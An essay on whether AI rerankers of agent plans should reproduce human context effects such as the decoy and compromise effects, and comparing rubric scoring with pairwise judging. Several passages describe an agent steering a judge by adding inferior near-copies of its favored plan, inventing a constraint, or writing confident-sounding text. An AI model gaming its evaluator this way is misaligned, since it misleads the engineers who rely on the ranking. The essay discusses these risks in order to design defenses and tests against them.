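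The claim that a reranker should reproduce human judgments is harder to assess. It is plausible when people have good reasons for their judgments and much less so when they are mistaken. Economists and psychologists have long disagreed about whether good reasons or mistakes explain why people's judgments of an option depend on the other options available.

### The diner and the apple

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the best-known defense of such choices in 1957. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells their example, in which a customer offered steak or fish orders fish, then switches to steak when the waiter mentions that frog's legs and fried snails are also available. The customer trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak, and knows from experience that only good restaurants serve snails and frog's legs.

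Suppose fish is worth 6 to this customer anywhere, while steak is worth 10 in a good restaurant and 2 in a bad one. If the customer thinks there is a 40% chance that the restaurant is good, steak has an expected value of 5.2 and fish is the better order. If the longer menu raises that chance to 90%, the expected value of steak rises to 9.2, even though the customer values a well-cooked steak as much as before.

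The economist Amartya Sen added two examples in 1993. A woman accepts a new acquaintance's invitation to coffee, but she would go home if he also offered her marijuana, because she would learn something about him from that offer. A party guest takes a pear from a tray with several pears and one apple, but would take an apple if there were two, because it's rude to take the last one.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish the guest from the customer and the woman. The customer already cared about the quality of the food, and the woman about the character of the company, and each learns about it from the options. The guest's criterion is about the other options, because whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is on the tray.

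Criteria like the guest's can matter when a plan affects several groups. Luce and Raiffa described an arbitrator who considers how far each party falls short of the best result it could have had. Suppose a company is choosing among four plans that affect its operations and sales departments, and wants to keep the larger of the two shortfalls as small as possible.

| Plan | Value to operations | Value to sales | Larger shortfall, all four plans | Larger shortfall, first plan removed |
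|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors operations | 10 | 0 | 10 | – |
| Favors sales | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Even | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leans towards sales | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The even plan is best when all four are possible. If the first plan is impossible, operations can get at most 5, and the plan that leans towards sales becomes the best. Removing a plan the company was not going to choose has changed its decision, for a reason many people would accept. A developer could build this into a reranker by calculating the shortfalls from the current candidates, but the candidates would have to be plans the company could carry out. Otherwise, the agent could change the winner by drafting an unrealistic plan that gives one department everything it wants.

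### Why the choices alone can't settle the question

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. One response is to describe the options more fully. If "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options, the party guest is consistent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues develop a general method for doing this, and Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, define rational choice relative to an external norm. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that Sen's main point still holds under their method. We have to know why the guest took the pear before we can tell whether the new description is right.

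Without a limit, new descriptions could justify any choice. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, study explanations that use several rankings, each applying to some of the menus. If every menu can have its own ranking, every possible pattern of choices has an explanation, so they count the fewest rankings needed to explain a pattern. The restaurant customer needs two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. As the number of options grows, almost all possible patterns need one ranking fewer than there are options, and an explanation with that many rankings explains very little.

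The number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices isn't a reliable test of whether they have a good reason for them. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy has a simple motive, but explaining those choices takes three rankings for a cake with eight slices and more for a larger cake. Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that a model should include such motives when we know them.

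A developer with a log of engineers' choices faces the same problem. The log may show that engineers choose B more often when a certain kind of extra plan is present, but the developer can't tell from it whether they learned something from that plan or were misled by it.

### Learning from the range on offer

The compromise effect may also have a reasonable basis. In *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect* (1995), Wernerfelt proposes that shoppers use the products on the market to work out what suits them. As *Extending Compromise Effect Models* summarizes the idea, people are unsure how much they value a feature but have a better sense of how their tastes compare with other people's. Someone about as keen on photography as the average customer can reasonably buy the middle camera if the shop stocks cameras to suit its customers.

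Kamenica's *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008) shows how the compromise effect can arise in a market where the products on sale carry information that buyers lack. The range of products can also affect how much weight buyers give a criterion. In three experiments and one natural experiment, Bertini and Wathieu found that people would pay more for high-quality products, and less for low-quality ones, when there were many similar alternatives. Their explanation is that people infer from the number of similar products that other buyers care about small differences in quality.

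In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer estimated how much of the effect such reasoning explains. They ran a standard experiment on context effects and also asked participants where they thought the available products lay on a scale of price and quality. From these answers, they calculated that inference alone would produce about two-thirds of the average effect. Inference has trouble explaining why the middle camera gained among people who had all seen the same range beforehand.

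Even when shoppers reason this way, the reasoning may not apply to an agent's plans. Shops choose their stock partly based on what customers buy, but an agent's three drafts may differ because the developer asked for three distinct strategies. If the drafts range from reckless to extremely cautious, the middle one isn't necessarily what an average company would want.

### Comparisons as evidence

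Howes and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that a dominated option can be useful evidence, even though it looks irrelevant and so makes the attraction effect seem harder to defend. In their model, a person roughly calculates what each option is worth and also notices which option is ahead on each feature. Both observations can contain errors, but the errors are partly independent, so using both leads to better choices than using either alone.

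A small example shows how a third option can help. Suppose an engineer has no idea whether A or B is better, so the chance that B is better is one half. The agent then drafts a third plan, D, and the engineer can see that B beats it. If the values of all three plans come independently from the same distribution, and no two are equal, there are six equally likely orders. B beats D in three of them, listed here from best to worst:

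- B, A, D
- B, D, A
- A, B, D

B also ranks above A in two of these three orders, so the chance that B is better than A has risen to 2/3. It rose because B has won a comparison and A hasn't.

Howes and colleagues simulated the full model on gambles from experiments by the psychologist Douglas Wedell. The model reproduced the reversals people showed for three decoy positions that favored one gamble. It also matched the human results in a control condition, where the decoy offered a smaller prize than either gamble and had no effect. Reversals became more common as the model calculated value less accurately, and they disappeared when the calculation was exact.

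If the rubric and its scores are correct, A is worth 6.4 and B is worth 5.6, and seeing B beat a third plan is no reason to change either value. But an AI judge's scores contain errors, so a reranker could sensibly use comparisons between plans to improve its estimates. The other plans would then affect B's estimated value without changing its actual value.

The example also depends on how the third plan, D, came about. Suppose the agent wrote D by copying B and leaving out the log of changes. B would beat this copy whether B was excellent or terrible, so the chance that B is better than A stays at one half. Howes and colleagues connect their result to the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens one of three doors to show that it hides no prize. The contestant's conclusion should likewise depend on how the host chose the door.

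Treating copies of B as independent plans can cause a large error when there are many copies. If B beats *k* plans that are all independent of it and of A, the chance that B is better than A is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). Beating five independent plans would therefore raise the chance from 1/2 to 6/7, but beating five copies of B, each with one useful step removed, should leave it at 1/2.

### Adding a plan to steer the choice

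A dominated plan that carries no information gives nobody a reason to change their preference between A and B. If a reranker reverses their order when such a plan is added, an agent can make B win by adding a worse version of B, without improving B or finding any fault with A.

Sellers already have an incentive to do something similar. Kamenica's analysis implies that a firm may be willing to lose money on an expensive product of excessively high quality because of what customers infer from seeing it in the range. *Optimal Product Line Design When Consumers Exhibit Choice Set-Dependent Preferences* models how a firm should choose and position its products when each one affects the appeal of the others. So even if customers are right to learn from a product range, sellers can design the range to influence what they infer.

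An agent might learn to write near-copies without anyone intending it. This could happen if training rewards the agent whenever a reranker or a user accepts its favored plan, and near-copies make acceptance more likely. A reranker that scores each plan separately doesn't create this incentive.

Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, tested whether people still follow a decoy when it matters which option they choose. They varied the difference in expected value between the options and found that the attraction effect persisted when the choice had consequences but disappeared when the difference was large. A reranker that copied people accurately would therefore be vulnerable to decoys mainly when the options were fairly close in expected value. Each mistake might do little harm, but the harm could add up if an agent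 made many such decisions.

### Preferences constructed in the asking

Calling the attraction effect an error assumes that there is a correct preference between A and B, which the third plan disturbs. Slovic questions this assumption in the 1995 article *The Construction of Preference*, arguing that people often form their preferences while answering a question, especially when the options are important, complex or unfamiliar. Lichtenstein and Slovic edited a 2006 book on this research with the same title.

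Slovic begins with a story about three baseball umpires that Tversky and Thaler used to describe three views of preference. The first umpire says he calls pitches as they are, the second says he calls them as he sees them, and the third says they aren't anything until he calls them. The third view best fits the research Slovic reviews.

Part of the evidence came from gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered them pairs of bets like this one:

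- The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The riskier bet had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Each bet was worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose the two about equally often, but set a higher selling price on the riskier one about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one, so their choices and prices implied opposite preferences.

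If the engineer has no settled preference between A and B to copy, an accurate representation could be a correct prediction of what the engineer will say when asked a particular question about a particular list, or a ranking that the engineer reaches through a careful procedure and is willing to defend. Slovic takes the second approach to difficult decisions and locates truth in the process rather than the outcome. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier compared the designers of such procedures to architects, who build something, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there.

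This view gives little support to copying the attraction effect. If the engineer has to construct a preference anyway, it would be odd to let a useless third plan determine the result. Gregory and colleagues recommended multi-attribute utility theory, which breaks a decision into criteria and weights much as a rubric does. But on this view, whoever writes the rubric also helps create the preferences it is supposed to measure. Slovic describes a similar worry from the philosopher Douglas MacLean, that doctors may shape a patient's preferences while explaining the treatments. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient.

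People have some preferences before they are asked to choose. Hardly anyone in the attraction experiments chose the dominated option, whichever one it was. Some inconsistencies also disappear with experience. Slovic reports two studies in which reversals between choices and prices disappeared in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. It's hard to tell whether those markets revealed a stable preference or taught people to give matching answers.

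### Three added plans

If anyone can state what the extra plan revealed, a developer can add that fact to the task description, delete the extra plan, and score the remaining plans again.

**A plan that reveals a hidden constraint.** Suppose the agent's third draft schedules its work around a billing job that uses the old server every night. Neither A nor B mentions the job, and A would stop the service for a whole night. To avoid interrupting the billing, the agent would have to spread A over several nights, which lowers its speed score from 8 to 5 and its total from 6.4 to 4.6. B now wins with 5.6, and would still win if the agent deleted the third draft. The reranker should change its order here because A's original score didn't account for the billing job.

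A judge who reads each plan on its own, as in GRASP, could miss this because plan A doesn't mention the billing job. The system can still score the plans separately if it first collects the relevant facts from all of them and gives every judge the same list. It should also check those facts against the server. Otherwise, an agent that invented a billing job could steer the choice more effectively than one that wrote a decoy.

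**An inferior near-copy.** If the third draft is plan B without its log of changes, it usually gives no reason to add to the task description, and A should stay ahead. Simonson's research on reasons suggests that an engineer who has to justify the decision may find B easier to defend with the copy on the list. But being better than the copy doesn't make B better than A. The copy could still be informative if it makes the engineer notice that logging matters and that A has no log either. In that case, the remedy is to add logging to the rubric and score both plans on it.

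It is less clear whether a reranker should copy the effect of an extreme plan that makes another look moderate. Suppose an engineer doesn't know how to trade speed against ease of reversal, but knows the company is about as cautious as most. If the third plan scores 1 on speed and 10 on ease of reversal, B is in the middle and seems the natural choice. If those scores are swapped, A is. The engineer reaches opposite conclusions from the same knowledge about the company.

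Which conclusion is right, if either, depends on where the plans came from. If the agent had collected them from companies that recently moved similar databases, a plan's middle position would be some evidence of common practice. If the agent had written a bold plan, a cautious plan and something in between, the middle position would be very little evidence. Without evidence from such companies, the reranker should ignore the extreme plan's effect on B. The engineer would learn more by asking what comparable companies did than by looking at where each draft falls between cautious and bold.

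### Predicting a choice and serving the person

In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) propose a "building code" for asking people about their preferences and say it should account for whether the purpose is design or prediction. The argument for copying context effects looks convincing partly because "reproduce human judgments" can refer to either purpose.

If a developer wants to predict which plan an engineer will approve from a list, the model should include the effects of the other plans, reasonable or not. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, provide one such model. The probability that someone chooses option *x* from a set *C* is

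$$P(x \mid C) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{z \in C \setminus x} u_{xz}\right)}{\sum_{y \in C} \exp\left(\sum_{z \in C \setminus y} u_{yz}\right)}$$

where $u_{xz}$ is the effect of option *z* on the appeal of option *x*. Suppose 60% of engineers choose A and 40% choose B when those are the only plans. If a near-copy of B adds 0.6 more to B's appeal than to A's, then among the engineers who choose one of the two original plans, only 45% choose A.

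A developer would need more data to fit this model than to fit the standard model that assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, since for eight options this model has 55 free parameters and the standard one has 7. The data would also have to include sets of different sizes. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size can never determine the parameters, so a system that always shows eight plans can't learn them from its own records. The model also estimates an effect for each pair of options, but an agent writes new plans for every task, so the developer would have to relate the effects to features of the plans. The developer would probably have to relate them to the person choosing too, since Hao and Lewis (2024) found that differences in how people rank the attributes partly explain who reverses a choice.

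When the agent will act on the engineer's behalf, it should serve the engineer's considered interests, meaning what the engineer would want after learning the relevant facts and seeing how the list of plans had affected their choice. A reranker should then copy people's judgments when they learn something from the other plans or care about a criterion that refers to those plans, but not when a useless plan changes their choice. A model trained on people's judgments need not repeat all of their mistakes.

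This standard gives the developer some power over the engineer, because the developer might dismiss a good reason as a bias. One safeguard is to show the engineer both answers, given with and without the extra plan on the list, and ask which should stand. An engineer who had learned about the billing job could say so, while one influenced by a near-copy would probably struggle to explain the difference.

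Both aims apply when the system prepares a shortlist and the engineer makes the final choice. Any shortlist leaves out some plans, so the developer can't avoid influencing that choice. But a model that predicts how each plan affects the choice among the rest could identify plans that few people would choose and that mainly shift support between the others. If such a plan contains no new facts, the developer can leave it off the list.

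## Scoring by rubric compared with judging plans side by side

A developer who wants to rank an agent's plans can have a judge score each plan against a rubric, or compare two plans at a time and pick the better one, a method called comparative judgment. Comparative judgment needs no fixed weights, so a judge can treat ease of reversal as more important for one pair of plans than for another. This flexibility may improve the ranking only slightly, because research on expert prediction suggests that fixed weights often lose very little accuracy in practice.

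### Why fixed weights often predict well

In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied clinicians who had used scores from a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each clinician's judgments. Although the sum only imitated the clinician, it usually matched the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician did. In 1979, Robyn Dawes argued that the weights hardly need fitting, because sums with equal weights often predicted outcomes at least as well as experts did, provided every criterion counted in the right direction.

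Consistency is part of the explanation. An expert may judge the same case differently on two days, but a weighted sum fitted to the expert's judgments leaves out this random variation. If half of the variance in an expert's ratings is random and the rest follows a weighted sum, the expert's correlation with the outcome is only about 71% as high as the sum's.

Correlated criteria also make the exact weights less important. If a plan that does well on one criterion usually does well on the others, most sensible weights produce a similar order. Suppose speed and ease of reversal vary equally from plan to plan and have a correlation of *ρ* with each other. One rubric weights them 0.6 and 0.4, and another weights them 0.4 and 0.6. The correlation between the two rubrics' totals is

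$$r = \frac{0.48 + 0.52\rho}{0.52 + 0.48\rho}$$

| Correlation between speed and ease of reversal | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.92 |
| −0.5 | 0.79 |
| −0.9 | 0.14 |
| −1 | −1 |

Swapping the weights changes almost nothing in the top row but reverses the whole ranking in the bottom row, where every gain in speed comes with an equal loss of reversibility, as it does between plans A and B of the database move. An agent that has to propose distinct strategies will probably draft plans nearer the bottom of the table, where the weights matter most.

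A weighted sum can approximate even a judge who doesn't add scores, as long as each criterion always pushes the judgment in the same direction. Suppose an engineer rates plans by multiplying their scores for speed and ease of reversal, and the two scores are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 10. The plain sum of the scores has a correlation of 0.93 with the product. The approximation fails when a criterion changes direction. Suppose an agent should ask for approval when an action is risky and not otherwise. If half of its actions are risky and it asks half the time whatever the risk, no weighted sum of "is risky" and "asks for approval" correlates with whether it handled approval correctly.

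Goldberg and Dawes could check predictions against an outcome, such as a diagnosis, but when a company chooses between plans A and B, no later event shows which it should have preferred. Goldberg and Dawes's findings are good evidence that fixed weights make judgments more reliable, but weaker evidence that people's preferences have fixed weights.

### A linear reward with 89 criteria

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, September 2026) applied a weighted sum to a much broader kind of judgment. The researchers started from the constitution that Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 criteria. Many rarely applied to the questions in the experiments, so the researchers used the 89 whose scores varied among the answers or that they wanted to adjust. Each of three smaller models scored answers on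 these criteria and ranked the same answers in light of the constitution. The researchers then fitted the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings.

Neural reward models are networks trained to give an answer a single score without separate criteria. On questions about helpfulness and harm, the weighted sums built with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B agreed with these models about as often as the models agreed with one another. The sum built with GPT-OSS 20B agreed with them less often, and agreement was lower on the other evaluations. So one weighted sum can approximate far more flexible models in at least one area. However, this comparison doesn't test agreement with people. Neural reward models also usually score each answer separately, so agreement with them doesn't show how other options affect preferences.

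The wording of the criteria accounts for much of the context. Gaebler and colleagues score overly harsh and overly soft feedback as separate faults. On a single scale from harsh to soft, the best answer would fall somewhere in the middle, which no constant weight could represent. Likewise, a factual answer loses no points for omitting criticism that nobody asked for. This is the same remedy as rewriting the approval item to refer to irreversible actions, applied to hundreds of criteria.

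For some criteria, the grader needs a second answer for comparison. For example, an answer that agrees with the user may be flattery or an honest opinion. To tell which, the grader checks whether the substance changes in new answers to the same question, asked without the user's opinion.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods directly on 30 tasks from a collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks included drafting counterarguments to a brief and drawing up a checklist for closing a stock purchase. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with points for good features and deductions for faults such as invented material.

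A fair test of the methods required a quality ranking that neither method had defined. Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore instructed to write answers at three levels, excellent, good and intermediate. Each level applied to analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance all at once. The model wrote 50 versions for each task at each level.

The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task, which produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

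| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in the intended order | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparisons did better on every measure, but the first row exaggerates how well a single lawyer did, because Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgments on a task before ranking the three levels. Each pair of levels on a task had about 17 comparisons. If 17 independent judgments each have a 67% chance of being right, the majority is right 93% of the time, compared with 64% of the time if each has a 54% chance. The second row is more relevant to a developer who asks one engineer to choose once, and it shows an advantage of 13 percentage points.

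The rubric scores were weak partly because most criteria didn't distinguish between levels of answer quality. When Yang and colleagues compared answers one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent answers got more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Changing the weights of the tied criteria couldn't have improved the order of the answers.

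The same pattern appeared in all eight AI judges that Yang and colleagues tested. Claude Opus 4.8 put 89.0% of pairs in the intended order by comparing them, and 46.5% by scoring them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 59.9% and 42.7%. A rubric result below 50% means that the judge ranked the weaker answer first more often than the stronger one. Deductions were a large part of GPT-5.4's problem. Its average credit rose from 9.4 points for intermediate answers to 10.3 for excellent ones, but its average deduction rose more, from 1.9 to 3.0. Without deductions, excellent answers outscored intermediate ones on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. A different fixed weight on deductions would therefore have prevented many of these errors. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' results.

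### Why changing weights may not be the cause

The answers were a poor test of whether the lawyers weighed the criteria differently from task to task in a way the rubrics couldn't capture. An excellent answer was meant to be better than a good one on all six qualities. If Claude followed its instructions, any positive weights on those qualities would have ranked the excellent answer first, so fixed weights also predict a preference for excellent answers.

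The rubrics may have measured the wrong things. Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 67 matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. A rubric that largely lists items to mention will miss much of the difference between shallow and deep analysis. The lawyers also applied the rubrics inconsistently, with only moderate agreement (0.442, where 1 is perfect) when several scored the same answer.

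Length is another explanation. In 99.3% of the pairs, the answer from the higher level was also the longer one, so always picking the longer answer would have recovered the intended order better than any lawyer did. Yang and colleagues tested this by asking 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of the earlier pairs again. The excellent answers stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker ones to be longer. The excellent answers' share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

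To estimate how much of the original advantage came from length, they assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter later hurt it. If *L* is the effect of length and *Q* is everything else,

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving the equations gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the advantage above chance. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the remaining share. The length effect may not all be bias, since a longer legal answer may cover exceptions that a short one leaves out. If *Q* is accurate, lawyers would pick the excellent answer 57% of the time when length favored neither answer. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs and length may have affected the rubric scores too.

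Yang and colleagues also tried answers with mixed profiles, such as strong analysis with poor precision. Choosing between two of these is closer to choosing between plans A and B. On 1,500 pairs, GPT-5.4 recovered the intended order 58% of the time by comparing the answers and 45% by scoring them. But no lawyers judged these answers, and the intended order came from the plain average of the six qualities, so the test favored a judge that weighted them equally.

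In *SoK*, an October 2026 review of the debate for law exams, Sebastian Nagl accepts that comparisons are the strongest challenge to rubrics when the aim is to rank answers, but notes that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. Real answers also differ in which legal issues they discuss, and rubrics are designed to record this. Nagl reports a study by Cope and colleagues of 205 student scripts from four US law exams. When GPT-5 had the professor's rubric, its scores closely followed the professor's grades, and comparing scripts in pairs with the same rubric did not improve the results.

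Nagl objects to comparisons mainly because a bare preference comes without reasons. A student can contest a grade more easily if it rests on stated criteria. Similarly, when an agent picks plan A for a live database, a rubric would show the engineer whether speed or something else determined the choice.

A cleaner test of whether weights change with context would have the same people score answers on every criterion and also choose between whole answers. A researcher could then fit one set of weights to the choices and check whether the remaining errors depend on the task or on the other answer in the pair. If they don't, the errors come from the criteria or from noise.

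### Travel plans

In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked 203 travel professionals which itinerary they preferred in 1,468 pairs written by language models. Both itineraries in a pair had passed basic checks, such as whether museum visits fell within opening hours. Three professionals judged each pair, and the majority choice became the label.

Qu and colleagues then asked AI judges to predict the experts' choices, either by scoring each itinerary separately from 0 to 100 or by comparing the two. When scoring separately, the judges gave equal scores to between 6% and 30% of the pairs, which we calculated from the accuracy figures with and without ties. Separate scoring looked much worse than comparison when these ties counted as errors, so the third column below estimates each judge's accuracy if a coin toss had settled them.

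| Judge | Separate scores, ties wrong | Separate scores, ties tossed | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.4% | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.2% | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2% | 59.4% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.6% | 59.2% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 54.3% | 54.5% |

With ties settled this way, the two methods are within 1.5 points of each other for every judge. Seeing both itineraries together forced the judges to pick one, but it doesn't seem to have made them better at identifying what the experts preferred. This suggests that a reranker could save compute by having the judge compare plans directly only when their separate scores tie.

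Qu and colleagues also built a weighted sum of features and searched for the weights that best reproduced the experts' choices. Code checked most of the features, such as how full each day was and how far apart the attractions were, and a language model judged the rest. With Gemini 3.1 Pro judging those features, the sum agreed with the experts on 61.2% of pairs, slightly more than any judge comparing plans side by side. The difference is too small to mean much, given that the 95% confidence interval for the version with Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 60.3%, ran from 53% to 67%. The sum also had an advantage because its weights were fitted to the experts' choices, which the judges never saw.

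All these figures are low, but two experts gave the same verdict on only 71.7% of pairs. Some of the errors that a fixed sum makes on such data come from disagreements between people, and no ranking that treats everyone alike can correct them.

The fitted weights changed with the type of request. Some requests gave only a destination and a length of stay, to which Qu and colleagues added preferences from a fixed list, such as a relaxed pace. Others contained the user's own description of the trip. The multiplier on satisfying preferences was 0.1 for the first type and 1.4 for the second, while the weights for general quality were the same for both. The difference may mean that the importance of preferences depends on the task. It may also reflect how preferences were scored, since code checked the listed ones and a language model judged whether a plan fitted the user's own words. The experts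 may have cared equally about preferences in both cases and found the first measure less informative.

### Records of agents at work

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on complete agent runs, including every tool call and its result. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 pairs of runs. The tasks involve multi-step planning, recovering from errors, refusing harmful requests and recognizing when the available tools can't help.

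The best side-by-side judge, Qwen-Plus, chose the preferred run in 70.0% of cases, averaged over seven groups of tasks. The best model that scored runs separately, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, reached 69.2%. The two models also differ in training, so the small gap doesn't isolate the effect of comparing. No single judge was best at everything. GPT-5 led on refusals with 84.8% but was right on only 45.8% of the hard multi-turn planning tasks, which is worse than guessing.

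Long runs caused more trouble for side-by-side judges, several of which fell below chance above 32,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads). Models that scored one run at a time declined more gradually. Wang and colleagues suggest that putting two full runs in one prompt doubles the amount a judge has to keep track of. Few pairs in the benchmark are that long, so the figures for the longest ones are probably noisy. A written plan is usually much shorter than a record of its execution, so length is less of a concern for a reranker that chooses before the agent acts.

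Some errors had little to do with the judging method. Judges rewarded agents for needless tool calls. When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges favored the agent that had finished the original plan.

Wang and colleagues labeled their benchmark in a way that limits what it can show about rubrics. Three AI judges scored each run from 1 to 5 against a rubric, and the run with the higher median became the preferred one. Another AI judge then compared the two runs directly. Wang and colleagues kept a pair only if both methods agreed, which removed the disagreements that matter for deciding between the methods. People audited 291 of the pairs, but they followed the same rubrics.

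### How AI judges react to the other options

When an AI judge compares two plans side by side, features of one plan that have nothing to do with quality can affect how it judges the other. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four Llama and Qwen models choose between pairs of answers. They then had the losing answers rewritten to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. This changed the verdict in about 35% of side-by-side judgments but only 9% of judgments based on separate scores.

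Another experiment by Tripathi and colleagues suggests why. They gave the judges pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, but one answer in each pair had a more appealing style. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same mark in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. Judges seem to look for a difference when they see two answers together, and to use an irrelevant one if they find nothing better. This tendency to pick a winner looked like an advantage in *JudgmentBench*, where the intended order always had a winner.

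The evidence on manipulation is mixed. Nagl cites a study in which adversarial phrases affected comparisons less than absolute scores, but an agent trained to win side-by-side comparisons could learn to write plans that sound confident.

Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a third answer affects the order of the other two. For prompts with four answers each, they had Llama 3 models rank answers A, B and C, then A, B and D. A rule that scores each answer separately would put A and B in the same order both times.

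| Judge | Third answer listed last | Third answer listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% reversed | 17.0% reversed |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% reversed | 13.5% reversed |

The larger model reversed A and B less often, but both models reversed them more often when the swapped answer came first in the list. The figures probably overstate the effect of the third answer somewhat, because many pairs of answers are nearly equal and a judge might sometimes reverse them even if it saw the same three answers twice. The test also can't show whether the reversals followed the pattern of the attraction effect, because C and D were ordinary answers, not decoys.

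Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) tested earlier models for that pattern in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters and choose between candidates with two equally important qualifications. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years' experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and another had the reverse. A decoy candidate had two years in clinical decisions and five in patient care, so only the first candidate was better than the decoy on both.

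With the decoy present, GPT-3.5 chose the dominating candidate more often for all six occupations tested, and GPT-4 did so for five. The exception was mechanical engineer, where the effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the dominating candidate. Warning the models about decoys in the prompt didn't remove the bias. GPT-4 also showed signs of the compromise effect, favoring the candidate with the most balanced experience when the third candidate was extreme.

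Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit this by submitting a fake, weaker CV alongside the real one. An agent could similarly add a near-copy of its favored plan.

Scoring each option separately doesn't prevent this if the judge can see the others. Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, asked people and language models to rate the credibility of web pages about COVID treatments. Models tended to rate a page of misinformation higher when it appeared alongside more obvious misinformation. A reranker that asks for eight separate scores in one conversation may have the same problem. Giving each plan its own context window, as GRASP does, avoids it.

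These two studies also bear on whether language models can stand in for people in tests of context effects. The simulated recruiters resembled people in several ways, such as being little influenced in their view of either main candidate by a decoy that was worse than both. But when Liu and He ran the same experiment on people and models, they found the decoy effect in more topics and conditions with the models. A developer who used those models to predict users' reactions would have got the direction roughly right but expected the effect in too many cases.

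The models in both studies are now several generations old, so we can't assume that these effects are the same size in current judges. Surface features still affect some newer judges more than others. In *JudgmentBench*, a formula that used only features such as word count, reading difficulty and the number of headings predicted GPT-5.4-mini's preferences fairly well, but predicted those of the full GPT-5.4 only slightly better than chance.

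A developer can test a judge by having it rank A and B with and without a near-copy of B, in every order of presentation. The developer should also repeat the ranking of A and B alone, because differences between those repeats show how many reversals to expect from noise.

### Criteria written for one pair

Some systems combine the two methods. *Open Rubric System* (February 2026) writes criteria for each pair a judge is about to compare. For plans A and B, such a rubric might cover how long customers would be without service and how much data the company would lose by going back. If both plans include the same user notifications, the rubric can leave notification out.

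A rubric written around the differences between two answers could address two of the problems above. In *JudgmentBench*, three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties, and such a rubric should produce fewer. It would also give the reasons that Nagl finds missing from a preference alone. Nagl notes that comparisons with a reason for each criterion are still untested in legal grading.

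If the weights may also depend on the pair, the lead of plan *x* over plan *y* is

$$D(x, y) = \sum_k w_k(x, y)\,\bigl(v_k(x) - v_k(y)\bigr)$$

With fixed weights, $D(x,y)$ is the difference between the two plans' total scores. If the weights depend on the pair, the formula can also represent an engineer who weighs the criteria differently when comparing A with B than when comparing B with another plan. Neither a fixed rubric nor a rubric written for the whole task can do this. A third plan can't affect the choice between A and B, because the judge never sees it.

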